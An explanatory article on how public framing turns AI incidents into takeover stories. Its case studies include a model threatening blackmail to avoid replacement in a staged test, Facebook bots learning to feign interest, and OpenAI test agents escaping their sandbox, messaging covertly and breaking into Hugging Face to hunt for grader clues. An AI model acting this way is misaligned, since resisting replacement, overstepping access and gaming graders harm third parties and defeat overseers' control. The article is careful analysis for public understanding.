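# AI incidents and the AI takeover story: how public framing affects the assessment of real harm

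## What counts as an AI incident, and what the takeover story says

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to harm. Most people learn of one secondhand, from a headline, a politician's speech or a social media post. The people who write these can draw on the takeover narrative, an old and well-known story in which an AI system escapes human control, pursues its own ends and gains power over people. To work out how much of what the public learns comes from the event and how much from this story, one has to be able to describe the event without the story, and know the story well enough to recognise it in a news report.

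### Incidents, hazards and tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed a vocabulary for describing the event. It rests on the difference between harm that has happened and harm that might. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or chain of events in which an AI system, through the way people develop or use it or through a malfunction, "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of at least one of four kinds:

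- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard is almost word for word the same, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

The four kinds of harm are broader than they seem. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and damage to a company's reputation counts as harm to property. Training a model on other people's protected work can be an incident before anyone has used the model. Deliberate misuse by a person also counts. The definition does not require the system to have malfunctioned or to have had goals of its own.

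Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI system to read prescriptions and work out doses. If the system puts a decimal point in the wrong place, a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose, and the patient's kidneys fail, that is an incident. The kidney failure is realised harm, meaning damage that has happened to identifiable people, property, rights or institutions and that a record supports, here the patient's chart and blood tests. If an engineer instead discovers the fault, which came in with a software update the hospital never checked, before any doctor has prescribed the drug, that is a hazard. If the system prints the tenfold dose but a pharmacist notices it before the medicine leaves the counter, that is a near miss, an event that stopped short of serious harm through luck or a safeguard. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards because they could have led to an incident.

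The OECD definitions have no separate category for test findings, which matter a great deal in AI. A test finding is behaviour seen in an experiment or staged scenario, with no effect outside it. For example, suppose researchers give the pharmacy system a fictional ward full of fictional patients, tell it that one more error will lead the hospital to replace it, and find that it leaves an error out of its log. This might qualify as a hazard if what the system did could plausibly lead to harm in a real ward, but somebody has to argue that it could. The near miss needs no such argument, because the wrong dose was sitting on the counter. An experiment whose effects spread beyond it has produced more than a test finding. By OpenAI's own account, this happened in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

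Other definitions differ. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, describe the AI Incidents Database, a public repository maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, as an index of "harms or near harms". The pharmacist's catch could therefore be listed there as an incident, while the OECD would classify it as a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), written for American researchers and policymakers, uses its own effects-based working definition. In everyday speech, people use "AI incident" more loosely, often including test findings. Readers therefore need to know which events were included to interpret a yearly count of AI incidents.

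The most severe category on the OECD's scale is the AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A machine takeover would qualify, but only once it had happened, because a disaster is a kind of incident. Something that could plausibly lead to a disaster is a serious hazard, and even that label requires an actual event or circumstance. Harm can be graded more finely, for instance by scale or reversibility, but separating what has happened from what might happen is enough to catch many of the confusions in reporting.

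### What a frame does

Two reporters can agree on every fact about the pharmacy and still write very different stories. Communication scholars call the difference framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as picking out some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular reading. Writers can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters using it presented civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

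This invented headline about the pharmacist's near miss performs all four functions: "Rogue hospital AI defied doctors and almost killed patient: switch it off, say families." The problem is a machine that endangers patients, and the cause is its refusal to obey doctors. The words "rogue" and "defied" add the moral judgement by presenting a misplaced decimal point as disobedience. The remedy is to switch the system off. A different editor might have written, "Pharmacist catches tenfold overdose after hospital skips software checks." Here the cause is a skipped check, the blame falls on the hospital, and readers have to supply the remedy. This is still a frame, since Entman does not require every text to perform all four functions. He also allows a single sentence to perform several.

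The facts a writer omits matter as much as those included. The first headline leaves out the pharmacist and the software update. To show how strong the effect of such selection can be, Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the sure option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it was described as letting 400 die, 22 percent chose it over the same gamble. News frames, however, rarely differ only in wording. The two pharmacy headlines give different information, and one makes a false claim, because the software never received an order to defy. Readers who reacted differently to them would be responding partly to that difference in information.

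Entman locates frames in the writer's mind, the text, the reader's mind and the culture, which he describes as a stock of commonly invoked frames. Because readers already know these shared frames, a headline can evoke one in a few words. A writer can make a point stand out by tying it to a familiar symbol. A picture of the Terminator above an article on dosing software, for example, can remind readers of the film's whole plot. Readers may not accept that plot, though, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

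### The plot and where it came from

The takeover story has five recurring parts. People create a machine to serve them, usually one stronger or cleverer than they are. It awakens or escapes confinement. It deceives them about what it is doing. It turns out to have a hostile aim that involves killing people or ruling them. The humans are helpless, at least until the end. Few versions give every part equal weight, and a writer can evoke the whole story with one or two of them.

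Stories about artificial beings turned to rebellion only late in their history. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) begins with Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help at his forge, and with Talos, a bronze giant who throws boulders at ships approaching Crete. These stories expressed wishes for an ideal servant and a tireless soldier. Darker hints appeared in medieval legends that scholars such as Roger Bacon had built a bronze head able to answer any question, but in those legends the head itself comes to harm, sometimes because of people who mistrust it.

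Stories of machines in revolt emerged in the age of the production line and mechanised war. The plot has hardly changed since, although the machine changes with each decade's technology. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", and its robots rebel against and destroy their creators. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, lip-reads two astronauts privately discussing whether to disconnect it, and starts killing the crew. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands its nuclear missiles to a computer, which joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make both governments obey. In the *Terminator* films, from 1984 on, a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity.

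Newspapers told the story of humanity's replacement before the films did, and they have reported on new computers this way for about as long as computers have existed. An Oxford University Press blog post (2018) collects press reactions to the first electronic computers. The pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE machine was described as "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb", and one article imagined humans going extinct as victims of their own brain products.

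The takeover plot belongs to a particular storytelling tradition, though Hollywood has exported it widely. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced a review of how fiction and the media portray AI, contrasted the aggressive machines of Western stories with the intelligent machines of Japanese fiction, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon.

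Even in the West, the takeover story is one of several. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal sorted 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of living far longer comes with a fear of losing one's humanity, and the hope of freedom from work comes with a fear of becoming redundant. The hope that machines will gratify every desire comes with a fear that people will stop needing each other. The takeover story belongs to the fourth pair, in which people hope that AI will give them dominance over others and fear that this power will turn on them in an uprising. In every pair, the hope and the fear differ in whether people control the AI. In their earlier essay, they trace the uprising story to a contradiction in wanting beings that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

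In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and showed those who had heard of AI a one-line version of each hope and fear. Forty-four percent recognised the uprising, behind only obsolescence (55 percent) and ease (53 percent). It worried 45 percent and excited 7 percent, and 30 percent thought it likely to come true. But the line respondents saw was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which mentions no rebellion, deception or killing, so a person could have recognised it from a sober lecture. When the researchers asked respondents to describe AI in their own words, a quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots, but only 14 people referred to fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. The survey shows that the idea of machines overtaking people was familiar and frightened many, but not that they got it from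 the cinema.

### The argument without the villain

Some AI researchers believe people could lose control of advanced AI systems. Their argument is similar enough to the film plot that journalists often use the plot to illustrate it, but the two differ in ways that matter when assessing an incident.

A pseudonymous writer, skluug, reduces the takeover story to two premises in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that regularly covers AI risk. People may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. The premises are connected to danger by what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals tend to require the same intermediate steps. For example, the makers of the pharmacy system might train it to minimize recorded dosing errors, intending it to dose correctly. But it could also meet that target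 by leaving errors out of the record, and if it learned to do so, it would be pursuing a goal its makers never intended. If it were also capable enough to plan ahead, it would have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't keep a record while it is off, and a reason to hide the missing entries from anyone who might correct it. More access and computing power would also help it, and none of this requires the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

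The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a machine that uses up the world's resources to make as many paperclips as it can. Critics sometimes read malice into it. *Malevolent superintelligence?*, a column in the London newspaper City AM, attributes to Bostrom the belief that intelligent machines "will be hostile to us", and dismisses the paperclips as something out of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a 1797 poem. But the poem fits Bostrom's example, because the enchanted broom is not hostile to the apprentice and is only carrying water as he told it to, though he cannot make it stop.

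Researchers who accept the argument disagree about how a loss of control would unfold. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have described a single system that quickly becomes competent enough to endanger humanity. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has described slower failures in a world that relies on many AI systems, some of which seek influence, which in his usage includes control of the military. The premises are also in dispute. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential AI risk. A more complete loss of human control would require machines to have gained more power first. A system needs far less capability to take an unwelcome shortcut than to defeat every attempt to stop it.

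Set against the five parts of the plot, the argument lines up as follows.

| Part of the plot | In the films | In the research argument |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | People build a machine more powerful than they are. | Agrees. This is the first premise. |
| Awakening or escape | The machine becomes self-aware, often at a precise moment. | Differs. Consciousness plays no role, and control may slip away gradually. |
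| Deception | The machine tricks its makers. | Partly agrees. Concealment is useful whenever overseers would otherwise correct the system. |
| Hostile aim | Hatred in some films, self-protection or a mission in others. | Agrees with the second group. Harm to people is a means or a side effect. |
| Human helplessness | People fight back, and have a chance. | Depends on how far the system outstrips people, which is in dispute. |

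The two sides most often misunderstand each other on the row about hostile aims. In 2018 Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put the Terminator on every article. When the journalist Kelsey Piper was asked on a podcast in 2021 whether AI risk was like *The Terminator*, she called the comparison damaging and ridiculed the idea of robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". skluug, who admits to having no relevant expertise, checked the dialogue and found no loathing in it. In the first film Skynet sees all people as a threat. In the second its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. HAL, too, turns on the crew because disconnection would put the mission at risk. skluug is right on this narrow point, and anyone can check it. Piper and Yudkowsky were rejecting the popular image of the film, the metal skeleton with red eyes, more than its script.

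skluug goes on to claim that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might in fact do so. That does not follow from the scripts. Cave and Dihal have a rival explanation, in which the stories grow out of the wish for perfect servants and would exist whether or not the danger did. The age and popularity of the plot are therefore no evidence for the researchers' argument, and for the same reason its origin in fiction is no evidence against it.

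A single event usually bears on at most one row of the table. When the pharmacy system drops an error from its log in a staged ward, that counts as deception, and it offers some support for the premise that systems can end up with goals nobody gave them. It is not evidence about whether such a system could resist a hospital administrator who can cut its power. Readers who know the films can easily fill in the other rows from memory.

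## How a technical event becomes a takeover story

Most people who read about an AI incident get it at fourth or fifth hand. A researcher writes up what a system did, the company announces it, a reporter turns the announcement into an article, and an editor writes the headline. Other outlets copy the story, often adding a film comparison, and eventually somebody may publish a correction. Anyone along the way can add an element of the takeover story or leave out a fact that would have contradicted it. In the summer of 2017, a Facebook experiment with negotiating chatbots became, in less than seven weeks, a story about machines that had frightened their makers into shutting them down.

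### Facebook's chatbots, step by step

The event was a bargaining game described in *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook's AI research group and Georgia Tech. Pairs of chatbots had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the items, adding up to ten points, and neither scored anything if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained the bots to imitate 5,808 bargaining dialogues between people. Then they had the bots practise on each other and rewarded them for the points they won, a method called reinforcement learning. When both bots kept learning during practice, their messages drifted away from English, because they earned no points for using English. To prevent this, the researchers let only one bot in each pair learn and kept retraining it on the human dialogues.

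Lewis and colleagues say little about the drift in the bots' language but are bolder about their tactics. Some bots began by asking for an item that was worth nothing to them and later gave it up as if making a concession. The researchers write that these bots had "learnt to deceive", a skill they note that children acquire rather late. The scoring is enough to explain the tactic, since a bot loses no points by giving up a worthless item. The researchers were therefore describing the bots in terms of motives before any journalist had seen the story.

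Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017. The researchers had written of "divergence from human language", and the company added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". This made a side effect of an incomplete reward sound like a deliberate invention. The same sentence in the announcement also included the fix, so a careful reader could still see that the problem had been resolved.

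The first news report, *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), was cheerful and presented the research as a step towards a personal digital assistant. The tone changed on 14 July, when the site Co.Design ran the headline "AI is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" The headline turned a programming mistake into a question about control, but the article was more careful. In it, Mark Wilson reported that Facebook had decided to make the bots stick to English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told him that when a bot's garbled message repeated a word five times, the bot might mean that it wanted five of an item.

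The comparison to the *Terminator* films came two weeks later. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017), a reprint of a timeline by the Indian fact-checkers BOOM, traces how the story spread. On 29 July the website Inquisitr took the bots' gibberish from Co.Design and compared the experiment to Skynet, the AI in those films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr on 30 July, the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian outlets that ran the story took it from IANS. None of them added any reporting about the experiment. The coverage left out the conditions of the experiment, including the fact that the bots were research programs no Facebook user had ever encountered, and described the fix as a shutdown. IANS also placed the shutdown a few days after a public quarrel about AI between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in late July,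 although Facebook had published the fix in June.

Some headlines attributed the shutdown of Facebook's chatbots to panic. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected several headlines, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), the *Sun* in Britain asked "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News declared an "artificial intelligence emergency".

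Corrections came quickly. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July, and The Register debunked it the next day. Facebook issued no company statement, but Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. He did say that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots drifted, and Wilson told BOOM he thought Facebook had probably shut the bots down briefly to reprogram them. "Shut down" was therefore a roughly accurate description of stopping a program run, but it would give readers a false idea of what had happened.

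None of the fact-checkers counted readers, so it is hard to establish how many people saw the corrections. But the false version was still circulating four years later, when Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) answered social media posts, some of which presented the research as recent. The experiment itself harmed nobody. It produced a fairly ordinary test finding, since other researchers had already seen bots invent codes when they had to work together.

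### The drone that never flew

The story of the US Air Force's killer drone had no real event behind it, although the officer who told it said, "We were training it in simulation." Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was speaking at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. He described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, with a human operator who could veto each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because vetoes cost it points. When its trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using.

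The society published his account in Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The passage, which the blogger Simon Willison (2023) copied at the time, presented the story as "one simulated test" in which the AI "then decided" that the vetoes were interfering with its mission. Its heading was "Is Skynet here already?", according to *Be Nice to Your Drone*, a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing. The society's report already contained the false claim, the wording that attributed intention to the AI, and the film comparison before the general press took up the story.

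Vice ran the story under a headline about an AI-controlled drone that "goes rogue" and kills its operator in a simulated test. According to the site's log of changes, its editors put quotation marks around "kills" at 8:37 in the evening on 1 June and stressed that no actual person had died. Shortly before one in the morning, they changed the headline and text again because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation. At 7:30, eleven hours after the first change, they added a statement from the society that Hamilton "misspoke" and that the drone was a thought experiment from outside the military. A reader who had shared the first version would have had to go back to the page to learn of the changes.

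A senior officer told this story and a learned society printed it, so reporters did not invent it. Their mistake was to publish before the Air Force had answered. The corrected Vice article also stretches the takeover frame, using "AI going rogue" to describe both a lawyer who filed invented court cases that ChatGPT had produced and a man who took his own life after a chatbot encouraged him to. Those were the harms in the article that had actually happened, and neither involved a machine escaping anyone's control.

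No drone harmed anyone, and the Air Force never ran the simulation, so there was no test result. Hamilton insisted afterwards that the outcome was "plausible", and he may be right. The story illustrates the same argument as the pharmacy system that leaves errors out of its record. An invented example can only explain that argument, while a real simulation result would have been some evidence for it.

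### Claude's fictional engineer

The AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 and described the results in a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and faults, published when it released the model in May 2025. According to Quartz, testers in one experiment asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails suggesting that the company would soon take it offline. Other emails revealed that the person behind the decision was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider "the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals", according to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement system shared its values.

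The 84 percent is a rate over rollouts, which are repeated runs of the model through a scene that Anthropic wrote to produce a hard choice. Fortune (2025) called the scene "highly contrived" and pointed out that it denied the model ethical options. Anthropic reported that when testers allowed a wider range of actions, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

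Most of this was in the articles, but much less of it reached the headlines. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* explained further down that the company was fictional, but its headline replaced the fictional engineer with Anthropic's staff. PC Gamer put the 84 percent figure in its headline without the conditions, and said only in the text that it "requires context". Someone who saw just the headline in a social media feed could not have known that. Axios did better in the same space with *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), which claimed an ability, something a test can show.

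The reports were not false, so correcting them meant restoring the conditions they had left out. The release also announced that Anthropic had for the first time placed a model at Level 3 of its four-level risk scale, and readers could easily connect this rating with the blackmail. Axios explained that the rating largely concerned help in making nuclear and biological weapons.

Nobody was blackmailed, but the result is still useful, although some people dismiss it as role-play. Engineers learn a good deal about a car from a staged crash test, though not how often the car will crash. Similarly, this experiment showed that the model is capable of the behaviour under conditions that people set up. Anthropic's own wording is suitably balanced. Quartz quotes the card as stating that all the versions Anthropic tested "can be made to act inappropriately" in the service of self-preservation.

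### Moltbook and the exposed credentials

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and people may only watch. It became famous at the end of January 2026. The agents are language models connected to software tools, so they can act on their owners' computers and across the internet. Some posts appeared to show agents asking for encrypted channels that humans could not read.

Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, described the reaction to Moltbook. One science website ran the headline "A social network for AI threatens a 'total purge' of humanity." Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to race beyond human control. Kahn interviewed Batra, the former Facebook researcher, about the resemblance to 2017, and Batra felt he was watching the same movie again.

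The evidence for a conspiracy was poor. Kahn reports that a researcher looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Kahn attributes the posts that agents did write to their training. Language models learn from huge amounts of human text, including science fiction and Reddit threads, so a request for a private channel is a likely post on a forum for bots. Batra suspects, plausibly, that the models had also absorbed the coverage of his own experiment, which would make the posts "an echo of an echo of an echo". Kahn cautions that an agent with access to real tools can still do damage even if it is only imitating a plotter.

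Meanwhile the site had a real problem, which the security company Wiz describes in *Hacking Moltbook*. Its researchers found that anyone on the internet could read and alter the site's database. The exposed data included 1.5 million API tokens, which work like passwords for software, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services. Wiz first contacted the site at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last repair was in place at 01:00, just over three hours later. AI did play a part. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had boasted that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site because AI wrote it, and the fault lay in a basic security setting that a human reviewer could have caught.

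Wiz documents that the data was exposed but does not report that any criminal took it. The exposure left thousands of people open to impersonation and revealed addresses they had reason to think were private. Under the OECD's definitions, this is at least a hazard, and it is an incident if the exposure itself counts as a violation of their rights.

The dates give little support to the idea that stories about plotting agents drew attention away from the leak. Those stories came first, but many appeared before the flaw was public. The news site 404 Media reported it, Wiz published its findings on Monday 2 February, and the mainstream press followed at once. A Reuters story, *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole*, led with the exposure. Fortune (2026) called it the more serious problem the same day, and the headline of TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook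 is a security disaster* did not mention plotting at all. The excitement may even have helped bring the flaw to light, since Wiz's researchers mention the site's sudden fame in explaining what drew them to it. Nobody seems to have measured which story more people read or remember.

The takeover story hid the people behind the agents. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found that they had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Readers who pictured machines talking among themselves had little reason to ask whose email addresses were in the database.

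### Five devices

Writers turned these events into takeover stories with a small set of devices, most of which fit into a headline.

Technical events most often become takeover stories through verbs of intention. "Decided", "tried", "escaped" and "chose" all imply a motive as well as describe an action. This wording is hard to remove once it has been used. Verdict, a business and technology site, covered the Air Force's denial under a headline about the claim that a drone "chose to kill its operator", so even the correction repeated the wording. Some of this language is harmless shorthand, and few people will be misled by hearing that a chatbot negotiates. It does harm when it attributes an aim to a system without enough evidence that the system had one.

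Another device is to leave out the people who set the task. Facebook researchers rewarded negotiating bots for scoring points, and the bots learned to feign interest in worthless items because doing so earned points. cxm.world's *Facebook Teaches Bots How to Negotiate. They Learn to Lie Instead* (2017) makes the lying look like disobedience by using the word "instead".

Writers can also report a staged test as a real event. The Decoder, a news site about AI, ran the headline "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced". All of this happened only within the test, and adding the words "in a test" would have fixed the headline.

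Counting many runs or copies of one model as separate actors makes them look like a group that could conspire. IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017) refers to several AIs, but there was one trained model, which Facebook described as practising negotiating "against itself". Moltbook's 1.5 million agents gave the same impression on a larger scale. The number of copies affects how much they could do at once, but it is a poor guide to how many separate systems have developed the same behaviour, because copies of a model share their training and so tend to share its quirks.

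The last device is the stock picture. IFLScience ran an image captioned "So when should we take over the world, chaps?" above its article about two text programs. The caption was a joke, but a reader scrolling past may see only the joke and the headline. Four years later, Misbar thought it necessary to explain that Facebook's bots had no bodies.

### Why people tell it this way

Companies have a reason to describe their products as almost alive, because such language makes the product seem powerful and the company less responsible. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* examines how OpenAI and Hugging Face announced the break-in of July 2026. In the article, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, argued that a company could have admitted it had botched an experiment, but the message he heard was "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". He called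 this "very good storytelling" and thought it worked because journalists "are on deadline" and so may repeat a press release's framing without examining it.

Klingebiel was inferring a motive from a text, and other facts in the same article complicate that inference. According to a co-founder of Hugging Face, OpenAI had contacted the company to take responsibility for the attack. Klingebiel also believes that the strategy backfires, because people who hear that AI is powerful and dangerous tend to resist it, for instance by protesting against data centres. His explanation does not fit the panic of 2017, which Facebook's researchers fought and gained nothing from. But Zachary Lipton, a machine learning scientist who mocked that panic in The Register, also blamed the big corporate laboratories for part of it. He argued that they were promoting their results aggressively in articles with the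 "look and feel of journalism" and little of its scepticism.

Reporters depend on these accounts. In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen describes a study of British AI coverage in 2018. Nearly 60 percent of articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen argues that this reliance mostly makes coverage too positive. It can produce a takeover story only when the official account already contains one, as the Royal Aeronautical Society's did, and a reporter with no other source then has little means of checking it.

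Checking takes time, and debunkers who write quickly can also make mistakes. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a mild open letter about research priorities in AI. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and the BBC for presenting the letter as a warning of doom without interviewing anyone who had worked on it. Musk then gave the institute's research programme $10 million, citing outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, and the author had to add a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

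Frightening stories also attract readers. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, cites a *Guardian* writer whose piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its best-case companion. But this is only one comparison, between a pessimistic article and an optimistic one. Editors choose between accurate and lurid headlines about the same incident, and the comparison does not show that the lurid headline would attract more readers.

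Weiss-Blatt mainly criticizes the campaigners. She argues that a network of wealthy donors has paid to spread the idea that AI may end humanity, and that reporters should tell readers who funds each warning. The advice is sound, and it applies equally to companies and to the campaigners' critics, including her. But a donor's interest does not make a warning false, and campaigners do not always welcome the coverage. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Popular Science that she was alarmed by how the press had portrayed the 2015 letter. No campaign group appears to have started any of the four stories described here. The clearest self-interest in those stories came from the Moltbook accounts whose posts about secretive agents advertised a messaging app.

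## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: the record and the coverage

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and copied private data. Exaggerated accounts of this break-in can't be corrected by pointing out how little happened, as they could be for Facebook's chatbots, which harmed nobody, and the Air Force's drone, which never flew. Some writers exaggerated the break-in as the rise of a machine civilization, and some of the people who corrected them understated it as software following orders. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts, so readers can check both versions.

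### What happened, and who knew

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In this test, an agent is one run of a model working on one task, and it proves it has broken into its target by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that its public products use to block dangerous hacking. It relied on a closed test environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. The agents got past those barriers, exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and used login credentials they found exposed online to enter Hugging Face's systems.

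Later arguments depend on what people at OpenAI knew and when. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, and partly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened | What staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents start leaving each other notes on the shared service. Some reach the internet. | Late in the month, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
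| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the service. | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the service. OpenAI takes it offline, closes the known gaps and restarts testing. | Responders find signs of an administrator-level intrusion. The leaders in charge are unaware of the message board. |
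| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new message board, get back onto the internet and find Hugging Face credentials. | OpenAI does not notice. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts them out. OpenAI does not notice. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. | It does not know whose models were responsible. |
| 19–21 July | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. | An alert on 19 July starts an investigation. OpenAI makes the connection on 20 July and announces it on 21 July. |

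OpenAI confirmed its own part in the break-in almost by accident. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Willison (2026) picks this out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about an automated grader, whereas the first accounts said they were stealing the answers to their test. The creators of the test, ExploitGym, estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into by the intended route. Agents stuck on such tasks soon worked out how to produce the flags another way. But they had read the research paper behind the test, and they expected the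 grader to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, and OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of this improved the agents' scores.

### The damage

In July, Hugging Face reported that an intruder had accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and obtained several credentials used by its services. The company had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or apps on its site, and it had checked that its released software was clean. It was still working out whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

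On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

The August technical report has a much longer list. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories, separate from the four accounts. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud services and staff messaging platform, and gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster of machines. They also took private files, including one of 731 megabytes from a user's account, and copied some private data into public datasets on the site. This at least partly answers the question Hugging Face left open in July, because that file belonged to a user. Much of the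 private data that OpenAI lists was test material of the kind the agents were looking for. The agents also changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but nobody merged it and it reached no release.

Someone who relied on July's articles would therefore underestimate how far the agents got. But the later list still includes only losses of data and of control over access, and neither company reports in these documents that the agents destroyed data or hurt anybody. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, every destructive command the agents gave to cloud systems ran in a mode that only shows what the command would do. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to rebuild compromised machines and replace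 credentials. It also called in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

### What the outside investigators did not examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings on the same day as the company's report. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune (2026). Theirs is far more detailed about what the agents did on the message board but leaves out most of the rest, so it is less complete than its length may suggest.

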